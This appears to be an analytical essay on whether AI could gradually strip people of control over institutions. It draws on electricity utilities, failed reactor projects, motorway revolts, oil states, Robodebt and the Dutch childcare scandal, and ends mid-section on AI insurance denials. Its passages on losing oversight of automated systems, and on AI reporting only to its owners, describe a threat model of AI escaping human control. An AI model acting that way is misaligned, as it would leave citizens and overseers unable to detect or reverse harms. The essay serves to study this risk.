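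One of Davidson's own proposals fits the pattern. He suggests that the government should tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. A person with $300,000 earning 4% would have $12,000 a year without asking the government for it again. But the arrangement would last only as long as later governments left the law and the accounts alone.

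Kulveit says more therefore depends on the state. Davidson asked why, since wages depend on the law too. A co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

The shell-game charge is a strong reply to anyone who defends one institution by assuming that the others will stay as they are, but it does not show that they will all fail. Courts depend on police and police depend on taxes, and these institutions have long supported one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that distortions in the economy, culture and politics may reinforce one another, but Davidson asked why three institutions that now serve people would not equally help keep one another doing so.

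### When handing over decisions is a loss

Davidson rejects the assumption, made in much of the argument so far, that people lose out whenever a decision passes to AI. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge of everything to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI were well aligned and much more capable than people, refusing to hand decisions over could be a worse mistake than doing so.

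Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. Under that definition, delegation can increase control. Suppose a region wants cheap electricity, clean air and few blackouts. If software brings it closer to all three than a committee of engineers did, its people have more control, although they make fewer of the decisions.

Kulveit responds first by asking whom the AI obeys. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, elected officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become close to a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson wondered why officials would accept that role in the first case, and why an AI that served the state would not protect citizens, since that is one of the state's formal goals. Kulveit believes that the nominal leaders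 of large institutions already serve those institutions more than they direct them.

Winner was cautious for a different reason. He argued that a government can do very well on the goals every industrial state pursues, such as employment, growth and defence, while more ambitious ones, such as workers' control of their factories, disappear. He called the ordinary goals those of the "technological maintenance state". He was answering an imagined reader who objects that a few flaws hardly matter because large systems still deliver what people want. AI would probably make the ambitious goals easier to lose, because its owners can measure growth and blackouts far more easily than they can measure whether people govern themselves.

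Delegation becomes a loss of control when people can no longer tell whether it is going badly, or can no longer take the decision back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps control of her health, provided she can get a second opinion and refuse the next operation. A grid company is in a similar position if it keeps a trained crew able to overrule its software. If it dismisses the crew and has no other way of checking the software, it has lost some control even if the power supply stays reliable.

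Human supervision costs money, and companies that keep it may lose ground to competitors that don't. How much they lose depends on whether the cost is paid once or every year. Suppose one company grows by 10% a year without human supervision and a rival grows by 9% with it. After fifty years, the supervised company is about 37% smaller than its rival. If supervision instead costs 1% of the company's size once and growth is the same afterwards, the supervised company is only 1% smaller. Sceptics tend to expect a one-time cost, since well-aligned AI could compete at full speed and still leave the final say to people. Kulveit's side expects the cost to continue because checking would remain slow and expensive. A co-author added that companies might know how to align AI and still skip it for this reason.

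### Time to respond

Davidson argues that a gradual problem is easier to deal with than a military coup or a sudden AI takeover. Those might leave no time to react, and the people or machines behind them would fight back. With a gradual problem, people would see it developing, understand it far better than anyone can now, and have powerful AI to help them. He therefore thinks most of the work on it can wait. If everyone were losing power, they would also all have a reason to stop it.

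The weak point is that people's ability to respond may decline too. Suppose public influence over a system falls by 5% a year, people notice only when they have lost a fifth of it, and they need at least half to force a change. They would notice in the fifth year and have until about the thirteenth to act. Eight years is enough to pass a law, but perhaps not to rebuild a workforce. If they noticed only after losing more than half, they would be too late, however slow the decline.

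These numbers are invented, and influence might fall in jumps or recover. But they illustrate that a slow loss of influence helps only if the warning comes early enough. Having good advice available might not be enough either, since leaders who could choose honest advisers still appoint bad ones. Davidson's objection is therefore a reason to watch closely, and it would defeat the case for alarm only if people could detect the loss while they could still reverse it.

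### What control did people have?

The remaining objection is that nobody has said clearly what people stand to lose. If most voters in a liberal democracy wanted a company to switch off a particular data centre, they could not simply order it to. The company would have property rights, courts might take its side, and even a very large majority would need time. Companies broke laws and rich people had more influence than others long before AI, so if control means that the majority gets its way, majorities did not have it then.

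The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found some evidence for this when they compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost.

One reply is that control comes in degrees. A majority that cared enough could pressure Congress into passing a law, and the president might well agree with it. One could measure a loss of control by how large a majority it takes to change a system's behaviour, and how many years. If 60% of voters can close a power plant within five years today, but in 2050 even 90% could not do it within twenty, people will have lost control they once had, even though it was never complete.

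This objection defeats any version of the thesis that begins with a public firmly in charge. It is weaker against the claim that institutions have treated people well because the institutions needed them, since that claim doesn't depend on the public having been in charge. The objection may even support that claim, because if majorities seldom forced governments to act, something else must explain why ordinary people in rich democracies got schools, hospitals and pensions.

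Gilens and Page noted that ordinary citizens often get what they want because richer people want the same thing. A factory owner in 1990 had good reason to favour public schools and hospitals, because she needed workers who could read instructions and were well enough to come in. If machines did that work, she might still favour schools and hospitals out of kindness or habit, but she would no longer lose money when they closed.

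## What stopped or turned earlier systems

The American electricity industry after 1945 is an unusually clear case of a large technical system losing momentum. It had almost everything Hughes thought kept a mature system growing, including expensive equipment, trained staff, friendly regulators and willing lenders. Yet after 1973 its growth fell by about two-thirds and never returned to the old rate. The historian Richard Hirsh wrote two books explaining why, one mainly about the industry's machines and the other about its managers' loss of political control.

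### Growth that suited everyone

American electricity demand grew by 9.8% a year between 1949 and 1959, according to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012*, a forecast from the US government's energy statistics agency. At that rate, demand doubles in about seven and a half years. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* gives an average of 7% a year from 1920 to 1973, so Americans used about 36 times as much electricity in 1973 as in 1920.

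In 1956 General Electric and Westinghouse joined with power companies in a campaign called "Live Better Electrically" to encourage households to use more electricity. Builders of all-electric houses could soon put a medallion by the front door. It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved, because electricity was also getting much cheaper. In 2004 dollars, a household paid $5.44 for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970.

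Prices fell largely because power stations got better. Edison's 1882 station turned 2.5% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. By the 1960s the average plant managed about 33% and the best about 40%. Plants also got bigger. Insull's company installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929, and by 1972 an American utility could buy a unit of 1,300 megawatts. Size saved money because of geometry. A steam pipe with three times the circumference takes roughly three times as much metal but carries nine times as much steam.

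Hirsh (2013), in *Fifteen years later*, calls the result a "utility consensus". Managers, investors, engineers, politicians and customers all gained from larger plants and cheaper power, so hardly anyone had a reason to object. State regulators could have questioned the utilities closely, but they had little money to match the utilities' lawyers and consultants. Hirsh and Sovacool add that the regulators enjoyed the prestige of overseeing an industry whose prices kept falling.

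### The machines stop improving

Power plants stopped becoming more efficient in the 1960s, several years before the oil crisis. The plants that reached 40% efficiency broke down too often, so managers went back to less efficient designs that they trusted. Then turbine blades distorted and furnaces developed faults in units above about 1,000 megawatts, so managers settled for smaller machines.

More efficient machines had previously protected customers from rising costs. A company that raises its plants' efficiency from 33% to 40% burns about a sixth less fuel per kilowatt-hour, enough to cancel a 21% rise in fuel prices. Once efficiency stopped rising, companies had to absorb such increases or pass them on. According to the publisher's summary of Hirsh's 1989 book at Blackwell's, most managers did not recognise how serious this was, or did not want to, and treated their troubles as a matter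 of finance or public relations.

In 1973 fuel prices rose sharply, and so did the interest utilities paid on their large loans. For the first time in decades, they had to ask regulators for higher prices. Customers responded by using less electricity. Consumption fell in 1974 and 1982, and it grew by only about 2.4% a year from 1973 to 2003. Hirsh reports that many state regulators, who had routinely approved new power stations, began telling utilities to help customers save energy.

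The EIA's figures show growth slowing in every decade after the 1950s, so the 1973 oil shock was not the only cause. Growth may have slowed before the shock because most households had already bought a refrigerator. The shock did so much damage because the industry could no longer offset higher costs.

Slower growth also made large plants a worse investment. Suppose a utility with a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts adds a 1,000-megawatt plant. If demand grows by 7% a year, customers need all of the new plant in less than three years. If demand grows by 2% a year, that takes more than nine years, and the company pays interest on the unused capacity until then.

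### Forecasts that followed the old trend

Planners were slow to believe that growth had fallen. A chart from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, shows that utilities' ten-year forecasts dropped from 5.7% growth a year in 1977 to 4.0% in 1980 and 2.2% in 1985. Compounded over ten years, the 1977 forecast means 74% more electricity and the 1985 forecast 24% more. A company that ordered plants in 1977 to match the forecast therefore had good reason to cancel many of them a few years later.

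*The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) examined the national forecasts of electricity demand published since 1974 by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body. The forecasts were all too high, and NERC cut its expected growth rate every year. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study by the consultancy National Economic Research Associates, suggests that the planners did not foresee a weaker economy, and that they either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response.

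Later errors suggest that the industry was not inflating these forecasts to justify its plants. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* reports that NERC later forecast growth of 1.9% a year after a decade in which demand had risen considerably faster. A forecaster who extends a trend will be too high when growth slows and too low when it picks up, which fits both errors. The United Nations, which had no commercial interest in power stations, made much the same mistake. BNN Bloomberg (2021) describes a UN forecast from the 1950s that was 7% too low for world electricity demand in 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000.

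But an honest mistake can still lead to building. Utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the early 1970s and eventually cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Orders had nearly stopped before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident worsened the nuclear industry's decline but did not start it. By 1984, Congress was considering whether to require utilities to show that they had tried every cheaper alternative before they could charge customers for unfinished plants (Congressional Research Service, 1984).

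### A minor clause lets in competitors

In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act as part of President Carter's response to the energy crisis. One obscure section encouraged cogeneration, in which a factory makes electricity and then uses the leftover steam in its own processes. Such a plant can use 50% or more of the energy in its fuel. The law also encouraged small producers that used wind, water or sunlight.

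Hirsh and Sovacool call the law's consequences for power companies the "least intended" of any in Carter's programme. Under the law, small plants turned out to produce electricity about as cheaply as the utilities' giant ones. This made the utilities' argument for their monopolies look weak, since they had claimed that one large company could always supply power more cheaply than several competing ones. Banks and equipment makers found new customers among the independent producers and had less reason to defend the utilities. In 1992 Congress let states open their markets further. Companies other than utilities owned 1.5% of the country's generating capacity that year and 34.7% in 2003.

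That last figure exaggerates how much independent companies built, because some states made utilities sell them existing plants. California was one of those states, and its experience also shows how easily a government can stop prices from affecting demand. The state froze what most customers paid while letting wholesale prices move freely. By early 2001 the largest utilities were paying 30 cents or more for a kilowatt-hour and could charge customers only about 6 cents. Demand kept rising because households' bills didn't reflect the higher wholesale prices, and Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt in April. When the state raised prices and paid people to buy efficient appliances, peak demand in June fell to 14% below its level a year earlier.

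So the old system's growth stalled and its managers lost much of their control, but the grid did not shrink or become easy to govern. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* reports that electricity consumption is growing again, having risen by 2.1% a year over the past five years after 15 nearly flat ones.

### How five reactors became one

The Washington Public Power Supply System is a more detailed example of how an expansion stops. It planned five reactors and finished one. It belonged to public utilities, so it had no shareholders pressing it to grow.

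Each utility in the region estimated its own future demand, or had the federal Bonneville Power Administration do it, and a committee added up the results to produce the regional forecast. The SEC (1988), the US securities regulator, found that the committee checked only the arithmetic. Some utilities ignored the effect of prices on demand, and when a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility might include it in its estimate. In 1974 the committee forecast average demand of 18,257 megawatts for 1980–81. Actual demand was 14,830, so the forecast was 23% too high. The error was about twice what the last two reactors, Projects 4 and 5, would have produced. Even the forecast made in 1980 for 1980–81 was 10% too high.

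People outside the committee had little reason to doubt the forecast. In June 1976 the head of Bonneville warned utilities that Bonneville might not be able to meet all their needs by mid-1983, according to Financial History (2022). The next month 88 utilities signed contracts for Projects 4 and 5 and promised to pay even if the plants never ran. The warning resembles Winner's pattern in which a system's managers publicise a crisis that calls for expansion, but Bonneville's head may well have believed the forecast.

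The estimated cost of all five plants then rose from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion in 1982, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Bonneville's wholesale price quadrupled between 1979 and 1983, and the average retail price nearly doubled. The bank argued that the plants had helped to destroy their own market, because their costs raised electricity prices and customers used less. The opposite happens at the invented power company, which uses discounts to find buyers for every new plant's power. But higher prices can't explain the whole slowdown, because demand grew by only 4% a year in the 1970s, instead of the expected 7%, and the steepest price rises came at the end of that decade.

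The supply system's staff knew that the published budgets were too low. They had calculated that the budgets adopted in 1980 had a 20% chance of being enough. That November they estimated that the five plants would cost $4.4 billion more. The managing director rejected their estimate and announced an increase of $1.38 billion, which covered a strike, some accidents and a few other known costs. One official later testified that the director had threatened to "summarily fire" anyone who disclosed the discussion too early. The full scale of the problem became public only in May 1981, when a new budget added $7.8 billion. The SEC criticised what the supply system had told investors but brought no enforcement action.

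By then the supply system had sold $2.25 billion of bonds for Projects 4 and 5, exactly what the plants were originally estimated to cost, but they were only 16% and 11% complete. It still needed another $8.9 billion. Insurance companies had become less important as buyers, and an increasing share of the bonds went to investment trusts that sold units to ordinary savers. One trust sponsor discussed the plants' problems in late 1979 but kept buying, partly because the bonds' high interest made the trust attractive. The banks that sold the bonds eventually said they could sell more only if the utilities immediately began paying half the interest. The utilities refused, and the supply system abandoned both plants in January 1982.

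In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that many of the utilities had never had the legal power to sign the contracts and did not have to pay. The default followed, and bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. One small island cooperative's share of the debt would have raised its members' bills by 60%, according to OPALCO's *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*. The court decided who would pay for the reactors, but lenders and utilities had already stopped them. Without lenders' doubts, construction might have gone on for at least another two years.

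### Cities that refused motorways

Highway builders did not face the same limit, because drivers were not charged more when a road cost more to build. From 1956 the US federal government paid 90% of the cost of interstate highways, so a state that refused a highway lost nine dollars of federal money for every dollar of its own that it saved. City residents still stopped some of these highways.

In 1959 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted against seven of the ten freeways planned for the city. In Memphis, residents sued to keep an interstate out of Overton Park. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that officials could route a road through a park only if they had no feasible and prudent alternative, and nobody built the stretch through Overton Park.

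In 1970, after years of protest, Governor Francis Sargent halted most new motorways in and around Boston. Sargent, who had earlier run the state's road-building department, said on television that "we were wrong" to think highways were the only answer. In 1972 he cancelled the main projects. Land already cleared for one of them later became a railway line and a park. In 1973 Congress let cities spend money meant for unwanted interstates on public transport, which removed much of the penalty for refusing the roads.

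Sargent's career supports Hughes's belief that people inside a system can change their minds. But he acted as governor, after voters had made motorways a political problem. The revolts also did not stop most of the national network, and many poor and Black neighbourhoods lost homes to it because they did not have the same influence.

### An agency that kept building

The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds America's levees, dams and river locks, has faced lawsuits, critics and disasters without losing its main role. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke through the levees in New Orleans and flooded more than 80% of the city. Sovacool and colleagues report that the federal government then gave the Corps $14 billion to repair and improve pumps, canals and about 220 miles of levees and floodwalls. Officials relaxed environmental rules to speed up the work. The rebuilding also damaged wetlands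 that would have weakened future storms. In some rural and minority areas the Corps never finished the repairs, and people moved back anyway.

The residents of New Orleans had homes, relatives and jobs there long before the storm, and most of them presumably wanted protection from floods. Officials' assurances that the levees were safe encouraged people to rebuild behind them, which looks like a system creating its own demand, because those people will need levees in future. But their wish to return is much stronger evidence of a real need than a sales figure at the invented power company.

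An earlier case is better evidence about the Army Corps of Engineers itself. In 2000 Donald Sweeney, an economist at the Corps, alleged that his superiors had made him change a study to justify longer locks on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers, which would cost about a billion dollars. The Army's inspector general largely upheld his complaint, but Congress still authorised the longer locks in 2007.

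The Corps and the Washington supply system were both public bodies whose studies were too optimistic and whose staff knew it. They differed in who paid. The supply system had to find new lenders every few months, and local customers saw its costs on their bills. Congress pays for most of the Corps's work with taxes from the whole country, while the benefits go to particular districts whose representatives want them. Two cases cannot prove that funding explains the different outcomes, but it also fits what happened to the power companies and the motorways.

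### After momentum

Sovacool and colleagues extend Hughes's account of how systems develop. They argue that a mature system, after gaining momentum, may go through three more phases. In reconfiguration, its managers adapt it and mostly stay in control. In contestation, others challenge that control. The last phase is decline, which many systems never reach. The phases can overlap or repeat.

Their cases of reconfiguration include operators who used a larger network to become choosier about customers. British electricity, gas and telephone companies concentrated on profitable areas and made life harder for poor households by imposing high deposits and prepayment meters, which cut people off when their credit ran out. The companies could do well without these households, even though the households needed the service as much as ever. This is an existing example of what Kulveit and colleagues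 fear on a much larger scale.

A crisis can force change quickly. In October 2000 a broken rail caused a fatal train crash at Hatfield, north of London. Engineers had found cracks at 1,850 places on the network a week later, and at up to 3,400 by the end of November. Trains slowed across the country, and the government had to reorganise the railway's finances and management. The railway continued, and in the paper's terms the crisis led to reconfiguration, as the flood in New Orleans did.

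All three of the paper's examples of decline involve a competitor. French railways' share of overland freight fell from more than 70% in the 1920s to less than 40% by the 1970s, as goods moved to lorries. American streetcars lost passengers first to informal taxis, then to buses and private cars. By 1937 only 4% of American cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone. British coal output fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, under pressure from gas, nuclear power, clean-air laws and a government hostile to the miners.

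In each case, people moved from one large system to another. Streetcar companies lost their dominance in American cities, but cars soon shaped those cities more thoroughly than streetcars had. The end of one system's momentum is therefore weak evidence that people have regained control, unless they had a real say in what replaced it.

### The cases historians choose

Sovacool and colleagues conclude that established systems have rarely declined completely in the past century, but they acknowledge that theories of large technical systems may pay too little attention to conflict and failure. Historians usually study a system because it grew, and studying mostly successes makes growth look hard to stop.

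Chance alone could produce such a sample. Imagine 1,000 new systems, each with a 50% chance of growing in any decade, whatever happened in the decade before. After seven decades, about eight of them will have grown every time. A historian who studied only those eight might well call their steady growth momentum, although each would still have only a 50% chance of growing in the next decade. Real systems don't grow purely by chance, and Hughes traced causes of their growth in company records. But the records of survivors cannot show how often the same causes failed to produce growth elsewhere.

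Shields describes the related danger of Whig history, which treats each development as the inevitable result of the one before. By the 1980s many historians of technology were trying to avoid this by studying the society around each machine. That helps explain why a machine succeeded, but it does not add the failures missing from the historical record.

The cases of systems that were stopped or turned are a biased sample too. The Washington reactors are well documented because they led to a record default and a federal investigation. If a utility board had quietly rejected a similar plan in 1974, hardly anyone would have written about it. A fairer study would start with a list that planners drew up before anyone knew the outcome, such as every reactor on order or every urban motorway planned in 1970. Researchers could then count how many went ahead and find out what stopped the others.

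### Which brakes need people inside

Whether these brakes would still work on an automated system depends partly on who applied them. Hughes counted customers and regulators as parts of the system, but the table below counts only employees and managers as insiders because automation would replace them first.

On that definition, most of what broke momentum came from outside. Staff who objected had the least success. The budget analysts in Washington could not get their estimate published, and the locks were approved even though Sweeney was right. Automation would therefore remove staff objections, which were the least effective check in these cases.

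That is less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders relied on what insiders told them. Lenders stopped funding the Washington reactors once they saw the realistic costs that staff had worked out. Engineers had to find the cracked rails before anyone could order trains to slow down. If software did this work and reported only to its owners, then customers, courts and lenders would keep their powers but might use them too late. The verdicts in the last column are judgments, since nobody has yet tested any of these checks on a system that runs largely without people.

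| What broke the momentum | Example | Did it depend on people inside? | Would it survive automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | US electricity growth fell from 7% to about 2.4% a year after 1973 | No. Customers cut back. | Yes, while people buy much of the output and their bills reflect its cost |
| Lenders | Projects 4 and 5 in Washington ran out of money | Partly. Lenders needed honest figures from staff. | Probably, if outsiders can check the figures |
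| Courts | Residents kept a motorway out of Overton Park | Mostly no, but officials had to obey the ruling | Partly. Somebody must be able to sue and to enforce the result. |
| Rivals | Independent producers challenged utilities, and buses replaced streetcars | No | Yes, though the rival may serve people no better |
| Accidents | The Hatfield crash forced changes to Britain's railways | Partly. Engineers found and reported the cracks. | Partly. Accidents would still happen, but outsiders would need access to the evidence. |
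| Voters | San Francisco and Boston rejected motorways | Mostly no, but departments had to stop work | Yes, while elected officials can cut off money and permits |
| Staff who objected | Sweeney exposed a slanted study, but Congress still approved the locks | Yes | No, unless the AI reports problems to people outside |

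## Whether institutions stay responsive when they need people less

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people largely because they need people in order to function. No country has replaced its workers and taxpayers with machines, so this has not been tested directly. But some governments have relied for decades on money that few of their citizens help to earn. If the argument is right, those governments should be less responsive to their citizens than other governments are.

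### States that live on oil

An oil field employs few people, and a government that owns one can pay for much of what it does by selling the oil abroad. Political scientists call a state with this kind of income a rentier state. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who noticed that such a government could expand without taxing anyone, which left it freer to bribe some groups and coerce others. Later writers summarized this as "no representation without taxation".

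Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country every year from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He then looked at whether the value of a country's oil, gas and coal exports, as a share of GDP, helped predict its score five years later. He controlled for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was one of the rich industrial democracies.

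Oil exports helped predict the score. In a country as dependent on them as Nigeria or Kuwait, where they came to about 45% of GDP, oil alone lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals had a slightly stronger effect, but exports of food and other crops did not lower the score. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them rather than to the government.

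Ross also examined why oil had this effect. Governments that relied more on taxing sales, incomes and profits were more democratic, and when he added taxes to the model, the effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding military spending shrank it by 6%. So the lack of taxation seems to explain some of the effect, but not most of it. Ross cites studies that found the same link in particular countries. The merchants of Kuwait and Qatar lost influence over their rulers after the discovery of oil, and Jordanians pressed harder for representation in the 1980s, when their government received less foreign aid. But he cites the political scientist John Waterbury too, who objected that taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts without producing demands for democracy.

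The result has a serious weakness, which Ross reported in a footnote. Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and in a comparison between countries, the effects of those other differences can look like effects of oil. A fixed-effects model avoids this by comparing each country only with itself at other times. When Ross ran one, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

### Two centuries of data

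Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo designed their 2011 study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, around that objection. They followed countries through time, using historical data that for some variables went back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make governments less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-dependent countries individually and counted only eight that resources might have harmed.

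Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and pointed out that no effect could have appeared in most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Even where oil was plentiful, a few foreign companies took most of the profit until the 1970s, when almost every oil exporter in the developing world nationalised its industry.

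Andersen and Ross therefore let the effect of oil differ before and after about 1980. They found no strong effect in the earlier period, but in the later one oil strongly hindered moves to democracy, even in a fixed-effects model. Since 1980, dictatorships without much oil have become democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person. For countries producing at least $500 worth, the ratio was about five to one.

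They also rejected the count of 53 countries. Most of those countries became a little more democratic, but countries without oil democratized more over the same years, so oil could still have slowed progress toward democracy.

Andersen and Ross's finding holds for any break between 1982 and 1990, and they had a historical reason to expect one. This partly answers the concern that researchers who look for a turning point after another study has found nothing might pick the year that gives them a result. The timing also makes the theory more precise, because oil made little difference to politics while foreigners took the profits, and the effect appeared once governments received the money themselves. By the same reasoning, a country whose AI companies were foreign and paid it little tax might not come to resemble an oil state, since its government would still need other sources of revenue.

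### When the oil runs down

If oil income makes governments less responsive, losing it should make them more responsive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic.

Many countries without oil also became more democratic in those decades, so the raw count proves little. The study's main estimate compares each country with the general trend among the 36. Scores showed no unusual movement in the ten years before the peak and began to rise just after it. Fifteen years after the peak, they were about 9 points above the trend on a 100-point scale. In countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points.

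Other changes followed roughly the order the theory predicts. In the 27 countries with figures for government revenue, revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Government violence did not increase while the protests grew, and later fell sharply. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

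This supports Kulveit and colleagues more strongly than a comparison of Kuwait with Denmark would, because the same countries changed as their governments lost an income that did not depend on the public. But the comparison with AI is weakest here, because a government whose oil field runs down can still tax a population with jobs and skills. Computing power does not run down in the same way, and if it did fail after forty years of automation, people who had never worked might have little to tax.

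### Norway, Iran and the Gulf

In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its GDP, not far below Syria's 15% and Venezuela's 19%, yet Norway remained democratic. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the country used state institutions to bring its oil wealth under political control. The government took a large part in production, taxed it heavily, and later put the surplus into a national fund.

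Ross had expected oil to harm democracy less in rich countries. In his model, a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil, with parties, courts and newspapers that could argue over the money. It also kept taxing its citizens heavily and relying on their work. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can withstand a large unearned income, but it cannot show what they would do if Norwegians were no longer useful to the economy.

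Smith and Waldner doubt that oil generally hinders democracy. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers, had ended their long dictatorships by the end of the century. Oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner find the pattern almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they think survivorship bias explains much of it even there. For example, a tiny emirate without oil might never have lasted as a separate country, so it would be missing from the data. The effect disappeared when they corrected for this bias.

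Oil money does not always protect a government from its people. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol observed, did not depend on an alliance with any independent social class, yet he fell in the revolution of 1979. An oil state still depends on soldiers who might refuse an order, and this may be its largest difference from an automated state.

Oil states also tend to spend some of their money keeping the public content, which Ross counted among the ways that oil weakens demands for democracy. Citizens of such a state may lose their say over the government while living comfortably on its subsidies, so their disempowerment is relative rather than absolute. Even in Brunei, the most dependent country on Ross's list, fuel exports were less than half of GDP, so the data include nothing close to an economy that needs almost nobody.

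### Robodebt

Every government needs some of its citizens more than others. Politicians court pensioners, who do little paid work and cost a great deal, because pensioners are numerous and vote. This is an obvious problem for the view that being needed protects people. People on unemployment benefit also cost money and do little paid work, but there are fewer of them. The Australian government's use of software to recover money from people on benefits provides some evidence of how well votes and laws protect a small group that the state does not much need.

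The scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the settlement of a class action against the government, explains its central rule. The software spread a person's earnings from tax records evenly over the fortnights under review, then compared this average with what the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the average was higher and the person supplied no further information, the system treated the difference as undeclared income and raised a debt.

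A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings for those thirteen fortnights. The software would divide A$26,000 by 26 and calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. The method works only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady.

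Under Robodebt, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Before the scheme, officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer reviewing a file could ask when the person had actually worked, but the new system left the person to prove that the debt was wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia says in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from answering the letters. Officials were supposed to exempt vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the markers that identified them often lapsed.

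A tribunal repeatedly ruled against income averaging, and several oversight bodies held inquiries. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The government still continued the scheme for almost three more years, and it won the May 2019 election. The people it had pursued made up less than 3% of the electorate. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it settled the class action and reduced the affected debts to zero.

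The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In June 2026, a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had collected.

Ministers and officials chose Robodebt as a policy, so it did not begin as drift. But Murphy found little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and he recalled the saying that one should usually suspect a blunder before a conspiracy. He thought the flaw in the averaging should have been obvious to the senior officials in charge. People were still running the agency, but their presence did not protect the public. Those who want to keep people inside automated institutions as a safeguard have to explain why those people would protect the public when these officials did not.

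Robodebt is weak evidence of how capable AI would behave. It used no advanced AI, and its basic error was to treat a person's average income as proof of what they earned in a particular fortnight. A modern AI system that had read the law and the case files might well have warned about this error. But the government would still have wanted to save money, and someone would have had to act on the warning. One scheme also cannot show that officials were careless because the people affected were unimportant to the state. To test that, researchers would need a comparable scheme aimed at people the government depends on, such as doctors or large employers.

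### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pursued tens of thousands of parents over roughly the same period, and its harshest rule did not come from software. Working parents received an advance to cover part of the cost of childcare. If a parent made a mistake in the paperwork or could not prove that she had paid her own share, officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not account for a few hundred could have to repay the full €10,000.

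From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and the scores helped determine whom officials checked. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection regulator later found that the authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model was fairly simple machine learning, not advanced AI, and people made the final demands. Early official estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the authorities later recognised many more.

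A lawyer inside the tax authority warned in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. The national ombudsman criticised it the same year, and a few members of parliament and journalists kept asking questions. The courts helped much less than in Australia. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The prime minister's party came first again in the March 2021 election, and he kept his job.

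Neither electorate removed the party in charge. Votes protect large groups, such as pensioners, far better than groups that make up a few per cent of the population, which depend on courts, lawyers and persistent outsiders. Both cases are therefore a doubtful guide to a fully automated economy, where people without jobs would be the majority. They could win any election, but officials, or the machines that had replaced them, might not carry out the result.

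### When an insurer's software says no

Private companies face a different temptation, because an insurer wants healthy customers but loses money on each expensive treatment. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a set amount for each older or disabled American they cover. A 2026 note in the Columbia Law Review discusses AI-generated denials of coverage in this programme.

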